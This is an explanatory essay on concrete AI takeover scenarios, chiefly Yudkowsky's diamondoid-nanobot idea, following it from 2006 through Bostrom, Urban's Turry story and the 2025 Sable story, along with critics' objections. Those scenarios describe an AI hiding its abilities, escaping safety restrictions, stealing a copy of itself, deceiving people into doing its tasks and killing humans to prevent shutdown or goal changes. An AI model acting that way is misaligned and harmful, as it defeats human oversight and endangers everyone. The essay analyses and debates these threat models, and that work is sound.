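# Nanobots and other concrete takeover mechanisms in popular explanations of AI risk

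## The nanobot scenario and where it came from

People who argue that artificial intelligence could drive humanity extinct are soon asked how it would kill us. They worry about superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and science. Such a system would start out as software, so it is not obvious how it could kill everyone. The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In his scenario, the AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spreads them around the world before anyone notices, and uses them to kill every human at the same moment. Popular accounts usually call the machines nanobots, though Yudkowsky has called them "diamondoid bacteria".

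The nanobots are a takeover mechanism, a specific physical or social means by which an AI might kill or disempower humanity. Other writers have proposed engineered pandemics or robots, which resemble things that already exist. Nobody has built a machine like Yudkowsky's, and the idea is hard to understand without some knowledge of protein chemistry and of a speculative branch of engineering that was most prominent in the 1980s and 1990s.

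### Proteins, nanofactories and "diamondoid"

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. A cell builds each one as a chain of smaller units, in an order that its DNA specifies, and the chain then folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as speeding up a reaction, carrying oxygen or gripping another molecule. Protein structure prediction is the task of working out the folded shape from the order of the units. For decades researchers had to measure most shapes one at a time in the laboratory. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, predicted many of them about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Protein design is the reverse task of finding a chain that will fold into a shape able to do a chosen job. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on design, though his early versions called both tasks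 "the protein folding problem".

The engineering half of the scenario is molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. The physicist Richard Feynman had said in a 1959 lecture that nothing in physics seemed to forbid arranging matter atom by atom. Drexler, an American engineer, developed the idea into a programme in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a precisely positioned tool would press chosen parts together so that a bond forms in one chosen place. In ordinary chemistry, reactive ingredients are mixed in a liquid or gas and collide at random. A nanofactory, which is still hypothetical, would use mechanosynthesis on a large scale and could build another nanofactory.

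GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short review by a nonprofit that advises donors, gives some of Drexler's own figures. Drexler pictured a desktop machine that, much like a 3D printer, makes objects from a data file, using molecules of common elements. He calculated that such systems could assemble a one-kilogram object, or double the stock of production machinery, in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). At that rate, the machinery could double sixty times in a week, multiplying the first factory by about a billion billion if raw materials and energy never ran short. They would run short, but the arithmetic explains why people who took Drexler seriously expected the technology, if it ever worked, to change the world very suddenly.

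GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether Drexler's proposal was feasible even in principle. It did find that he preferred to start with soft biological molecules that assemble themselves in water, use them as a crude construction tool, and build stiffer and more precise machines from there. Yudkowsky's scenario follows the same order, but an AI does the work instead of a research programme.

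The word "diamondoid" has two meanings. In chemistry it names a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the simplest of which is adamantane. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use it loosely for any stiff, strongly bonded, diamond-like material. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, quotes a definition from a nanofactory research group that includes carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. A chemist and a nanotechnology enthusiast can therefore picture different substances when they read Yudkowsky's phrase.

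### The chapter of 2006

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft dated 31 August 2006, contains an early full version of the scenario. Oxford University Press published the chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (Yudkowsky, 2008).

Yudkowsky's argument in the chapter starts from an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human, and so does more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Anything it wanted done in the physical world would still depend on the speed of human hands and delivery vans, so he reasoned that it would first seek what he called "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology suited this purpose because its basic operations would be fast, and because atoms are a ready supply of precise,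 identical parts, so machines made from them could copy themselves and multiply exponentially.

Yudkowsky then sketched a path in which the AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, has commercial laboratories make some of them, and gets somebody to handle the results through payment or deception. The proteins form simple molecular machinery, which builds better machinery. He estimated that this would take about a week once the AI could solve the protein problem. He cautioned that the whole scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of", and that with thousands of years to reflect he might well think of something better. He said the AI would choose another path if one were blocked, and compared this with a hacker who chains together several small weaknesses in a computer system to gain full control.

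In the chapter, an AI with such machines would rearrange matter to suit whatever goal it had, and people would die as a side effect. It "need not bother with marching robot armies", Yudkowsky wrote. His most repeated line comes from this passage: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky also supposed that a friendly AI with the same machines could eliminate disease in general, including cancer. He considered nanotechnology itself dangerous, and hoped that safe AI would arrive first because it could help people cope with other dangers.

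The example looks less eccentric in the context of its time than it may now. People in Yudkowsky's circles already expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive and argued mainly about when. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted it for the 2020s. Yudkowsky added the claim that a fast enough mind could develop it within about a week.

### From the chapter to a popular story

Magazines also paired AI with nanofactories in cheerful accounts without any killing, using nearly the same mechanism as Yudkowsky's chapter. Anissimov and Mijic wrote a weekly miniseries for *GOOD* on the singularity, the supposed point at which smarter-than-human minds transform the world. Michael Anissimov was then media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI. He answered the objection that people could unplug such a machine, or that slow humans and factories would hold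 it back, by arguing that a superintelligence could get around human industry by making factories that make themselves. His nanofactories would run on sunlight and natural gas and produce houses, greenhouses and medical equipment at a tiny fraction of today's cost. He thought superintelligence might be the most direct route to them.

By about 2013 Yudkowsky was telling a longer version to counter the assumption that an AI would need to get rich before it could become powerful. In it, the AI ignores money and uses custom proteins to make a first set of tools, then uses those to make a second and a third. It ends with "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology", which lets it make what it needs without buying anything. Yudkowsky said that what followed hardly mattered from a human point of view. This version included the word "diamondoid" but not yet the bacteria or the massacre.

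The nanobot scenario had a clear shape by 2014, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reproduced Yudkowsky's protein steps in a box under Yudkowsky's name and fitted them into a longer plan. The AI first conceals its abilities while it gathers resources, then acts in the open, perhaps beginning with a "strike" that removes human opposition. Bostrom suggested that a self-copying weapon might spread over the whole world too thinly for anyone to detect and then act everywhere at a set time, though he thought a superintelligence would probably find a better method. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) credited his standing to "bringing order to ideas" that might otherwise have stayed on the odder parts of the internet. The nanobot scenario is a good example, since his book gave it phases, a motive for secrecy and a respectable publisher.

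Far more people probably met the nanobot scenario through a cartoon-illustrated post on Tim Urban's blog. The second part of his long two-part explainer of superintelligence, in Wait But Why (2015), centres on a story about a machine called Turry. A start-up with 15 employees builds Turry to write advertising notes by hand and to keep improving at it. The employees let it use the internet for an hour. A month later they begin to cough, and within five minutes they are dead. More than 99 per cent of humanity dies within the hour and the rest by the end of the day, while Turry continues writing notes.

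Urban first leaves the deaths unexplained, then explains them using Bostrom's phases as headings. Turry had pretended to be less intelligent than it was (covert preparation). It had talked its way onto the internet (escape), where it tricked hundreds of people into small tasks, including deliveries to DNA laboratories that started a population of self-copying nanobots. The nanobots spread to every square metre of the Earth, multiplied once more, and together released a toxic gas (the strike). In Urban's account, that last round of multiplication takes them from a few per square metre to thousands per square *millimetre*, an increase of roughly a billionfold, or about thirty doublings.

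Urban's story differs from Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter in two ways. First, the AI in the chapter is indifferent to people, who die as a by-product of its using the planet's matter for something else. Urban's AI, Turry, is also indifferent, but it plans the deaths because its makers might otherwise switch it off or change its goal. Second, Yudkowsky presented his path as one guess that a better thinker would improve on, while Urban narrates his as events. Urban warns elsewhere in the post that human brains cannot predict what a superintelligence would do, but readers are more likely to remember the coughing in the story.

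Urban also told his readers about "gray goo", an older fear that self-copying machines might accidentally run out of control and consume every living thing. He estimated that this would take 130 doublings at 100 seconds each, or about three and a half hours. Drexler, who coined the term, emailed him after publication to say that the idea "belongs with the zombies". In a more careful account to GiveWell that same year, Drexler said that runaway replicators are possible in principle but would have to be designed for the purpose, so nobody would make one by mistake. This answers the fear of an accident fairly well, but is a much weaker reply to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI designs the nanobots deliberately.

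The post reached a wide audience. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called its two parts "a perfect primer for the layperson". Y Combinator (2018), introducing Urban on its podcast, said that millions of people had read his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the search for alien life. That figure covers all three subjects, so the audience for Turry alone was smaller, but it was still much larger than that of an academic collection.

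### "Diamondoid bacteria" and the same second

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" was a late addition to the scenario. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* traces the first known use to a tweet by Yudkowsky of 15 September 2021. A Google Scholar search by titotal found no matches, and the few on the ordinary web led back to Yudkowsky. Somebody may have used the words in conversation earlier, but they do not come from nanotechnology research, and titotal guessed that Yudkowsky meant them as poetic licence to make the machines feel more real. Both words are still relevant to the argument, since real bacteria show that self-copying machinery of that size can exist. "Diamondoid" adds the claim that a designer could build it from something much tougher than protein.

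Three days after the tweet, Yudkowsky used the phrase again in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He expected no warning because he thought an AI that had decided to take over would hide until its chance of success had risen from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999. Tiny "diamondoid bacteria", already in place around the world, would then kill everyone "during the same 1-second period". In his argument, a slower or patchier attack would give people time to respond in some way that the AI had failed to foresee.

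Yudkowsky argued that the expansion of the universe limits how long an AI would wait before acting. Distant galaxies are passing permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted as much matter as possible would lose a little with every delay. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. On that figure, such an AI should wait another year if doing so would improve its odds by more than about two in ten billion. Yudkowsky allowed that the prospect of a rival AI project would make it act sooner. His argument assumes that the AI is no longer at any risk of being caught while it waits, which is a large part of what his opponents dispute.

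Tallinn replied that he could see "no obvious bugs" in the scenario and would love to see others challenge it. Readers of the published exchange were less comfortable. One asked how anything could reach every human body in the same second, including people in the middle of a national park, and said he could not picture a diamondoid bacterium or see why it should be diamondoid. A colleague of Yudkowsky's answered that the machines would have copied themselves throughout the atmosphere beforehand, so everyone would already be carrying some. For the material itself, the discussion cited Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky had called the scenario "concretely-visualized", but while its timing was concrete, the machine was described only by a name and a reference to that book.

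Most people now quote the version in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster that Yudkowsky posted in June 2022. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of human abilities.) It follows the familiar route from ordered proteins through a crude first nanofactory to better machines. In this version, the machines live on sunlight and common elements from the air, drift around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and act on a timer. Everybody on Earth falls over dead "within the same second". Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not a prediction of what it will do. He also criticized people who used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding and who had gone quiet since AlphaFold 2. He had a point about the doubters, but AlphaFold 2 predicts how a given protein chain will fold, and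 the scenario requires the much larger task of designing new proteins that build machinery.

Yudkowsky gave his widest audience the least detail about how an AI would take over. His March 2023 article for TIME argued that governments should halt the training of powerful AI systems worldwide, and it led to a question at a White House press briefing. The article contains neither "diamondoid" nor "nanobot". It describes the mechanism in one sentence, which says that laboratories already make proteins from emailed DNA sequences, and that this would let an AI that began on the internet create artificial life forms or "bootstrap straight to postbiological molecular manufacturing". The rest of his argument that humanity would lose consists of comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program or the 11th century fighting the 21st. Much of the angry reaction ignored the proteins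 and focused on his willingness to see rogue data centres bombed.

In reply to titotal, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, after the strong bonds that hold diamond together, because "diamondoid" led people to focus on the lack of any known way to make such things. He had used similar words when answering questions after his 2023 TED talk. The story in his 2025 book with Nate Soares is about an AI called Sable. Critics had already taken up the older phrase, and it is still associated with him.

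Yudkowsky and his allies defend the nanobot scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Critics think it makes the whole case for AI risk look like science fiction. A third group shares the worry about AI but would rather explain it with pandemics, robots or other familiar means. The three groups disagree mainly about whether anyone could build such machines, whether an AI could design them without years of experiments, how each added detail affects the probability of a scenario, and how vivid stories affect readers.

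## Why some advocates name a mechanism they do not expect

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would probably kill humanity with a method no human has thought of. He offers diamondoid bacteria only as a lower bound on what it could do.

He argues that if an ordinary person can think of a way for an AI to kill everyone, a superintelligence can think of it too, because it is far better at planning and science. It can also look for other ways and choose the best. If the person's idea would work, whatever the AI chooses should therefore work at least as well. If a critic finds a flaw in the idea, the AI would already have noticed it and would do something else.

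Defenders also have practical reasons to give an example. Many people cannot see how a computer program could hurt them, and refusing to describe any method sounds evasive. Self-copying machines also address the doubt that an AI could survive without people, who supply its electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed everyone too early would soon stop running, but machines that build more machines out of sunlight and air would quickly end its dependence on people, without the AI first having to take over the world's factories.

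### Chess moves and air conditioners

Yudkowsky gave a short version of this defence on stage in 2023, after a TED talk. The host pointed out that an AI would have to escape its controls and start commanding resources in the real world, and asked him to "just paint one or two possibilities". Yudkowsky first explained why this was hard. Nobody can predict exactly where a stronger chess program will move, he said, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

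He then asked the audience to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it. The heat escapes outdoors, and the gas then expands and cools. A medieval craftsman with good enough drawings might build every part correctly and still be surprised when cold air came out, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature.

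After that Yudkowsky did offer some possibilities, warning that they would become harder to follow as he went on. An AI might be extremely persuasive, or might exploit the human brain in some way that we do not yet understand. It might use an infection that made people easier to persuade. It might build new forms of life, or skip biology and build tiny machines held together by much stronger bonds than those that hold proteins together. The host concluded that Yudkowsky's real guess was something more devious than any of these, and soon moved on to why an AI would want to harm anyone.

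The two comparisons in his answer support different claims. The chess argument, the older of the two, dates from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. In it, he asked what he could predict from his belief that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was a brilliant player, given that he could not predict Kasparov's moves. He imagined a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for either man in any position. He concluded that his belief in Kasparov's superior skill was still more than ignorance because it predicted the result. He expected the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss would count against that belief.

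Chess has fixed rules that even a weak player knows, so a beginner who loses to Kasparov can recognise checkmate and can usually work out afterwards how it happened. Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner example to describe a worse situation, in which the loser does not know all the rules. He argues that a superintelligence might win by a method that would make no sense to us even if somebody described it beforehand.

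The air conditioner shows that such surprises are possible, but it gives little indication of how large they might be. Physicists and chemists now know far more about how matter behaves than anyone did in the 11th century, so an ordinary room may hold fewer surprises. Yudkowsky sensibly suggests that an AI might look for surprises in the human brain, since people understand the brain much less well than they understand gases.

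### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a longer answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book for general readers. In the first of its three parts, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The second part is a story about an AI called Sable, and the third is about what governments and citizens should do.

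The story begins in the near future, on the day Sable finishes training. Sable gets around its safety restrictions, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It considers many ways to gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares write that one of them works, and that it does not matter which. The one they follow is a virus. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in the online magazine The Argument, describes an infection that spreads easily and seems mild but later causes a great many cancers. Sable knows that people will turn to AI for treatments. According to a review by a self-described semi-outsider, human institutions weaken and give Sable more and more computing power in the hope of cures, and Sable uses it to replace human workers with robots.

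Self-copying machines appear only near the end of the 2025 story. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, lists the last stages, in which Sable improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space. Sable has more or less won before it has any molecular machinery, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter got its power from such machinery. The change makes the story less dependent on Drexler's ideas, because the catastrophe no longer requires nanofactories, which some readers may think are impossible.

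On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. They say that every detail in a story about the future is another chance to be wrong, and that they cannot predict the order of future inventions any more than the weather on a particular day next month. They set the story close to the present because a later date would have forced them to make up more technology.

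They also think an accurate story would have been less convincing. They ask readers to imagine describing the present to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car, listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. A true explanation of social media or widespread obesity would need so much background that it would sound absurd. They expect the real future to be full of similarly strange details, so they call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

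They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories to show that different routes lead to the same outcome. Instead they sketch three other ways the story might begin. In one, researchers find a better way for AI to learn or remember. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody has a new idea. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI slowly spreads through the economy, and people patch each problem as it comes up. Everything is mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday when the world's AIs have become able to push humans aside if they act together.

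These alternatives vary how AI becomes powerful, and say very little about how humans then lose. For that part, readers have only the virus and the assurance that some other option would have worked equally well. A hundred stories might persuade more people than one, but the authors would have written all of them, so the number would not be independent evidence. (Whether many possible routes make the outcome more probable is a separate question, taken up later.)

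Yudkowsky and Soares write that the arguments in Part I, rather than the story, "ultimately carry the case". They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything turns out well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to control or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, and it is useful because it sends readers back to two claims that people can argue about without any story: that AI is hard to align, meaning hard to give goals that are safe for people, and that a superintelligence would be very powerful.

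Some readers find the approach helpful without accepting the book's thesis. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, for example, calls the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. Other reviewers ridiculed Sable.

Kraus makes a more useful objection, that the story's assumptions are unrealistic in 2025 and even less likely in a world with AI as capable as Sable. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful laws about AI, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

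The usual lower-bound reply is that an AI would take a different route. That works well against doubts about the virus but badly against Kraus, because he questions how everyone else behaves in the story, and a different route would still need inattentive people. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a separate argument that real governments and companies would be as careless. The Argument's reviewer supplies part of one, noting that people already paste long stretches of AI-written code into their own computers and run it without checking. The reviewer also doubts that anyone would follow even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence.

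### What the chess comparison takes for granted

A mechanism sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if it would work. If machines made of diamond-like material cannot copy themselves, even a superintelligence could not use them, and the example shows nothing about its abilities. Similarly, a weak chess player who explains that Kasparov could win by moving a rook diagonally has not found a lower bound on Kasparov's ability, because the rules forbid that move. Without at least one example that would work, the defence has to rely on the general claim that the better planner wins.

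We can trust that claim in chess because everyone agrees on the rules and on what counts as winning, the players start with equal forces, one player's gain is the other's loss, and both are trying to win. Statisticians also use records of huge numbers of games to calculate ratings that predict results. None of this exists for a conflict between an AI and humanity. Critics of the comparison ask why we should picture all humans as one player and all AIs as the other, whether an AI would be trying to win anything, and whether "winning" means killing everyone or just ending up with more resources.

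The starting position matters too, because an AI would begin without an army, factories or legal rights. Chess players can test something similar by taking pieces away from the stronger side. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, worked out what should happen to AlphaZero, a chess program by DeepMind. It used Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

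1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The post rated AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500. By this formula AlphaZero should score more than 99 per cent in an equal game. But the post valued a pawn at about 200 points and estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen. The grandmaster would then have the 1,000-point advantage and should win almost every game. The post concluded that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence". It added that even with all its pieces, AlphaZero had lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, another very strong program.

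titotal, the physicist who traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", tried a real handicap in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*. An ordinary player lost to Stockfish in normal games but could beat it when it started without its queen. A large enough material advantage seemed to make up for an enormous difference in skill.

Chess programmers then built LeelaQueenOdds, a program designed to play without its queen, and it did extremely well against strong human players. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that its opponent will reply perfectly. When it starts a queen down, every line of play loses against perfect replies, so it has little basis for preferring moves that would confuse a human. LeelaQueenOdds models its opponents as strong but fallible people, and steers towards positions where people go wrong.

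This result is evidence against the forecast that a missing queen would decide the game. The calculation underestimated a machine that understood its opponents, and an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing might understand us very well. But Stockfish's general strength was not enough to overcome the handicap. That took a program built for the purpose, which could practise repeatedly against an opponent under the same rules. A takeover would allow far less practice, though an AI could rehearse parts of it in simulation or try small deceptions that nobody notices. Nobody knows how large a chess handicap would match humanity's advantage, so neither result can show whether that advantage would be enough.

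### Predicting the end without the steps

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the future is easy to predict when almost every path leads to the same place. Soares made a similar point in Clearer Thinking's 2025 podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, saying that it is easy to predict that AI will become very smart but hard to predict when.

Sceptics reply that people who can predict an end point can usually predict some of the steps too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month. Epidemiologists who expected Covid-19 to infect millions of people within five months also had expectations for the second month. Climate scientists cannot forecast the weather on a given day in 2100, but they make projections for 2040 and 2070 as well as 2100, which others can check. On this view, it is reasonable to ask for the intermediate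 observations that follow from the theory, but not for unrelated details such as the asteroid's colour.

An outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to it, and defenders often mention such cases. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is one half multiplied by itself sixty times, or about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the final mixture of a reaction, although the short-lived substances formed on the way are hard to observe.

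In each of these cases the confidence comes from a law that people have tested many times. Physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, and chemists know which mixtures are stable. The defenders of the nanobot scenario have general arguments about intelligence and a history of more capable groups displacing less capable ones, which give some support but far less than a measured half-life does. A person can coherently be sure of the outcome and unsure of the steps, but that confidence needs a basis, and here the basis is the arguments in Part I of the book.

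Three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, attack those arguments directly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is a story. In the chapter on why AIs would have alien goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary creatures and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no research on real AI systems. Their criticism therefore applies to the arguments that are supposed to support the book's case without the Sable story.

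Barnett and his co-authors want a theory that predicts something about today's systems, though they do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes claims only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable", since nobody could find it wrong in time. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its makers never trained it for, and AIs rarely if ever turn out to be plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its real goals are. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody believes it without some specific reason.

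Their essay drew several replies, including a point-by-point answer by a reader called S.K. on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. S.K. noted that no current AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI would gain nothing by trying, and both sides should expect to see no murderous plots. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an "unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments look worse than they are, and summarised each of the book's chapters in a few plain sentences to show that they contain an argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replying to Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangers can only appear in very capable systems. The reader held that a logical argument about such systems is still evidence, and that people can dismiss a demonstration in a weaker system as only a toy.

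Soares had given the best form of this reply a month earlier. Early humans who were good at finding food and raising children might have cared about reproduction itself, or about things like sweet food and sex that led to reproduction at the time. Both theories predicted the same behaviour until people invented birth control. Soares says the helpfulness of current AI likewise does not show whether it cares about helping people or about something that only accompanied helpfulness during training. He looks for evidence in cases where the theories differ, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions although they can say, when asked, that this would be wrong.

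I think this answers the charge that the theory makes no contact with present evidence.

It does so only in part, because both sides can cite the odd cases as support. Barnett and his co-authors say that flattery, cheating and even antisemitic outbursts are recognisably human failings, so they are poor evidence of alien goals. S.K. replies that human goals would be little comfort, given what humans have done to each other. A clearer test would be a behaviour that one side predicts and the other rules out.

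Such a test is harder to find because Yudkowsky expects secrecy. He told Jaan Tallinn that an AI bent on takeover would hide until it was almost certain to succeed, so he and an optimist would both expect a quiet period but disagree about whether a disaster would follow. The theory can still be checked in some ways, because an AI has to be quite capable before it can hide well. Less capable systems with dangerous goals should sometimes make clumsy attempts that people catch. Barnett and his co-authors expect a long middle period of this kind. They compare future AIs with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either, and they expect people to find and correct problems along the way.

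Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections made while an AI is weak may fail once it is strong enough to kill everyone, and that people will not get a second try. A critic quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an exchange about the book, objects that the book's story makes the gap between these stages look wider than necessary, because its AI, Sable, gains both the ability and the desire to escape practically overnight. Soares says his case does not need a sudden jump or an AI that rapidly improves itself. If so, the argument does not depend on that part of the story.

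### The argument without its examples

Without the nanobots, the virus and every other example, the case still consists of four claims: companies will build an AI that plans far better than any human, it will pursue long-term goals of its own, those goals will leave no room for human survival, and the better planner will win the resulting conflict.

The examples were meant to support only the last claim, and some readers accept it without them. The Argument's reviewer, a parent, compares humans who hope to contain a superintelligence with five-year-olds who plan to trap their parents in a room and eat ice cream. The children fail because they do not know what would give them away. The reviewer finds this comparison more persuasive than any story and mostly criticizes the second claim, arguing that companies might build something that answers questions very well but has no long-term goals.

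Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A modern army wins with tanks, aircraft and the industry that makes them, and a modern general who had to fight with the cavalry's own horses and sabres would have a much smaller advantage. An AI would start without its equivalent of the tanks. The comparison assumes that it could get them before people stopped it, which is the point in dispute. Comparing an AI to a parent dealing with a child has a similar problem, because parents have keys, money and physical strength as well as experience.

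An explanation of AI risk must therefore still include some account of how an AI would get from thinking to physical power, though no particular account is essential. Kraus writes that intelligence is not the same as power. He suggests that better security at AI companies and laboratories, and cheaper AIs that watch the more capable ones, would block many of Sable's routes to power. He also doubts that an only moderately superhuman AI could easily invent microscopic factories.

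The examples also affect what people think governments should do. If an AI could build its own infrastructure within weeks, it would be too late to write laws or organise a defence once the trouble began, so governments would have to act beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. If an AI needed years and a great deal of human help, there would be more chances to notice and respond. Yudkowsky and Soares use their story of the ordinary Tuesday to try to defend the ban in this slower case too, since people might rely on AI for years without seeing that it had become able to replace them. That scenario does not require nanotechnology, but it requires a great many AIs to act together against people before anyone can stop them.

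## Why critics say the example discredits the argument

Yudkowsky offers the nanobots to help doubters picture how an AI could win, but many critics think they give doubters a reason to dismiss everything else he says. Some find the scenario too absurd to discuss, and others object to getting a story where they expected evidence. Yudkowsky's invented technical terms put off some scientists. Even some people who share his worry say that nanobots feel unreal to them. Any of these complaints might be a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would kill everyone, to look for a better example, or just to trust Yudkowsky less.

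### "Utter madness"

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal reported that Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the effective altruism movement, had called the phrase "patently ridiculous" and used it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay on the subject, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, does not use those words but is just as harsh.

Torres quoted Yudkowsky's answer to someone who asked how an AI could leave no survivors. The answer began with an infection that makes people suggestible and ended with the diamondoid bacteria. Torres asked whether any of this made sense or sounded like "utter madness", and cited the astronomer Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

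Torres also anticipated the reply that a superintelligence's technology would look like magic to us, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal. Torres objected that once magic is allowed "literally anything goes", so the AI might destroy us by magic or might not. Torres added that the reasons for expecting an AI to want us dead are also products of human reasoning, so they could be wrong in ways we cannot understand.

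The other reply is that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so great. Torres argued that the same reasoning would stop you from ever sneezing again if somebody warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe.

The sneezing example does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because he thinks extinction is the likely result of building a superintelligence, not a remote possibility. The point about magic is harder for him to answer. He asks people to accept that they may not understand an AI's methods, yet to be confident about its goals and who would win. He responds with the comparison to Kasparov, which the nanobots do not strengthen.

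Torres later agreed with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig article attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This time Torres compared such a system to people who destroy ant colonies when they build a road. Torres still thinks that nobody is close to building one and wants a permanent ban, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to build one once it knows how to do so safely.

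In 2023 Torres rejected the conclusion because nobody could give a plausible account of how the killing would happen. Two years later Torres accepted that it would hold if someone built such an AI, without giving any account of the weapon. So even for this critic, the absurdity of diamondoid bacteria was ultimately a problem with the example and did not settle the argument.

### Fiction in place of evidence

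Several reviewers of the 2025 book complained that it used stories in place of evidence. In his Spectator review, *The end is nigh*, James Ball (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", weak technical analysis and worse geopolitics. He compared its parables to a school play about road safety, and noted that sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly.

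Ball also made a more serious objection. He thought the book explained current AI well and then argued that a much more advanced AI could easily kill everyone, but skipped over why safeguards would be bound to fail. Safeguards fail in the story of Sable only because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way, so a better-written story would not fill this gap in the argument.

Clara Collier reached a similar view in *More Was Possible*, though she takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and edits Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. She found parts of the Sable story plausible but teased the authors for including a "Yudkowsky classic", tiny machines with the strength of diamond.

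Collier's main target was the assumption that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. The story relies on this assumption, and by her count the book's introduction gives it two sentences. "Details matter", she wrote, because different takeover stories call for different policies. If a single AI races ahead, it may make sense to place very strict controls on computer chips. If several competing AIs become dangerous over some years, people will have chances to catch them misbehaving and learn from it. Yudkowsky denies that his case depends on a sudden leap, but Collier's point explains why readers cannot always treat a scenario as mere illustration, since it may contain a premise that the authors have not defended elsewhere.

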